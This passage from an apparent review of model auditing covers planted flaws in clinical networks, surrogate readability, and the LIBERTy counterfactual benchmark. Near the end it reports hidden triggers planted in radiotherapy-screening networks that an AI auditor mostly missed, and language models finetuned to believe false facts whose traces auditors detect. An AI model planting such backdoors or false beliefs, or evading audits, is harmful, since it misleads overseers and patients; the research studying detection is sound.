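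Some of those 23 might be justified. "Clean" only means that nobody planted a flaw, and a step that passes the check really is in the model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, had a similar difficulty with small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. They had to change the training because three networks intended as healthy controls each made thousands of errors. Even with better controls, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, given only the networks' weights and the clinical rules, cleared just two of five healthy networks without being forced to give a verdict.

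An accurate description of the model could also be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, and 11% of them held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that the training data didn't support, 33% of the rest held, about the same as for a simple regression scan (30%).

### Reading 128 terms

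Someone who can query the target can already get a patient's risk from it, so the surrogate is useful if it shows them how the model behaves. A list of 128 coefficients does this poorly. If age appears in one linear term, six hinges and four products, the effect of being ten years older is the sum of up to eleven changes, and it depends on the patient's other conditions.

Counting terms exaggerates how hard a surrogate is to read, because all the hinges for age add up to a single curve that a reader can see in a plot. If we count each curve once, the analyst's 42 terms become 22 coefficients, three curves and two interactions. A typical surrogate from Astra has about 25 coefficients and curves, plus about 25 products. The products are the hardest part to interpret because each one changes the meaning of two other effects.

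*Context-Adaptive Inference* treats the choice as a trade-off, which amounts to minimising

misfit + λ × size,

where λ is the amount of fit that a reader would give up to avoid one more term. Going from 42 terms to 128 reduced the unexplained variance from 4.1% to 2.4%, or about 0.02 percentage points per extra term. The longer surrogate is the better choice only for a reader whose λ is lower than that. If nothing simple fits, the same paper suggests adding readable summaries, such as plots of single effects or a short set of rules.

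Another option is to set a maximum size for the surrogate and then search for the best one within that limit, using the optimisation methods in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. That review also describes hybrid models, in which short rules handle some cases and a black box handles the rest. The share of cases that the rules handle measures how much of the system a person can follow.

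Liu and Yang regard the 128-term surrogate as a description to test, not one a clinician could read at a glance. A doctor would probably find it more useful to have a short surrogate with a list of where it departs most from the target. Each planted flaw takes only a sentence to describe.

### Counterfactual texts from a known graph

Toker and colleagues bring known answers to models that read text. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence, job applicants' personal statements, and the kind of patient descriptions used in the concept-graph study. For each dataset, they wrote a causal graph and an equation for every concept. A nurse's length of service, for example, is

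service = 0.8 × age group + noise,

rounded to 0 (4–9 years), 1 (10–19 years) or 2 (20–25 years). GPT-4o then turns the values into a text, following a template and a *persona*, which is a set of background details about the person.

To make a counterfactual, they go through three steps:

1. Keep the noise, template and persona of the original text. Suppose the nurse is in age group 1 (34–44) and the noise is 0.3. Service is then 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which rounds to 1.
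2. Change one concept, for example by moving the nurse to age group 2 (46–55).
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Service is now 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, which rounds to 2, so GPT-4o writes an interview with an older nurse who has also worked for longer.

The difference between the target's outputs on the two texts is the reference effect of the change. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without access to the counterfactual.

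Toker and colleagues scored each method by the error in its estimates (0 is perfect) and by how often it ordered two effects correctly. The averages below cover five target models and three datasets, except those for concept erasure, which was suitable only for the disease data and three of the models.

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Match to similar texts, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
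| Match on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the target's internal state | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Random guessing would get the order right about half the time, so the last two methods look no better than chance. The way ties are scored may partly explain this. On the disease data, counterfactuals written by a language model got the order right only 10% of the time for Llama-3.1, which is too low to result from random guessing.

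The best method also had an advantage on one target, a DeBERTa model trained on the task, because it measures similarity with DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on the same task. The method's error was 0.16 for that target but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next-best method's error was 0.52.

Even this method can miss an influential concept. GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants depended most on work experience, education and race, but the method listed education, work experience and age. An auditor who relied on it would not have learned that race was among the top three.

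### The data's graph and the model's graph

The causal graph that generated the data doesn't necessarily describe the model. In LIBERTy's disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, but a model given the text infers the disease from the symptoms. Changing a symptom in the text can therefore change the model's diagnosis, though it doesn't change which disease the patient has. An explanation that reproduced the data's graph would be wrong about the model.

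Arrows that agree may still differ in strength. The table shows how strongly the applicants' true ratings and the models' predictions respond to three concepts. Each figure is the total change in the probabilities of the possible ratings. The first three models were trained on LIBERTy's data, but GPT-4o was not.

| | Education | Work experience | Age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.91 | – |
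| T5 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 70% |
| DeBERTa | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.36 | – |

T5 was the most accurate of the trained models, yet it responded to work experience only a fifth as strongly as the true ratings did. Qwen was the least accurate, but its response to work experience was the closest to that of the true ratings. A benchmark that scored explanations against the data's graph would penalize a correct explanation of T5. LIBERTy avoids this by measuring the effects on each target separately.

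Its reference effects still don't show which concepts a model uses directly. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, and the counterfactuals change those too. A model that didn't use gender could therefore still show an effect of gender.

Planting a flaw through the training data carries the same risk that the model won't fully learn it. In their simulation study, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65 by 3.0 on the log-odds scale, but the trained network's output for that group fell by only 1.6. When they planted a relationship, they used a network only if it had learned at least half the intended strength.

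### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. The flaws in the stroke models were large, and each fitted one of the three forms in which Astra had to report problems. An accidental flaw might be a small error spread over ten inputs that no single report describes.

In Nusrat and Nusrat's results, Claude's success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Claude diagnosed all 15 networks that ignored a rule or applied a shifted threshold. These flaws were visible in single units of the network and could also be detected with simple statistics chosen for each type. Three other networks had a hidden trigger that made them accept certain faulty requests when the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, and Claude found the trigger in only one of them.

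Planting a flaw can also leave traces that natural training wouldn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. Comparing each model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after this training often revealed the subject of the training. An auditing agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the models learn the planted property less well.

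Planting the same flaw at several sizes would be more informative than a single detection rate, because it would show where detection starts to fail. Among the reversals in the stroke models, Astra missed the smallest, which had an original effect of 0.29, and found the next smallest, at 0.44. This is only weak evidence of where detection starts to fail, because the two flaws involved different risk factors in different models.
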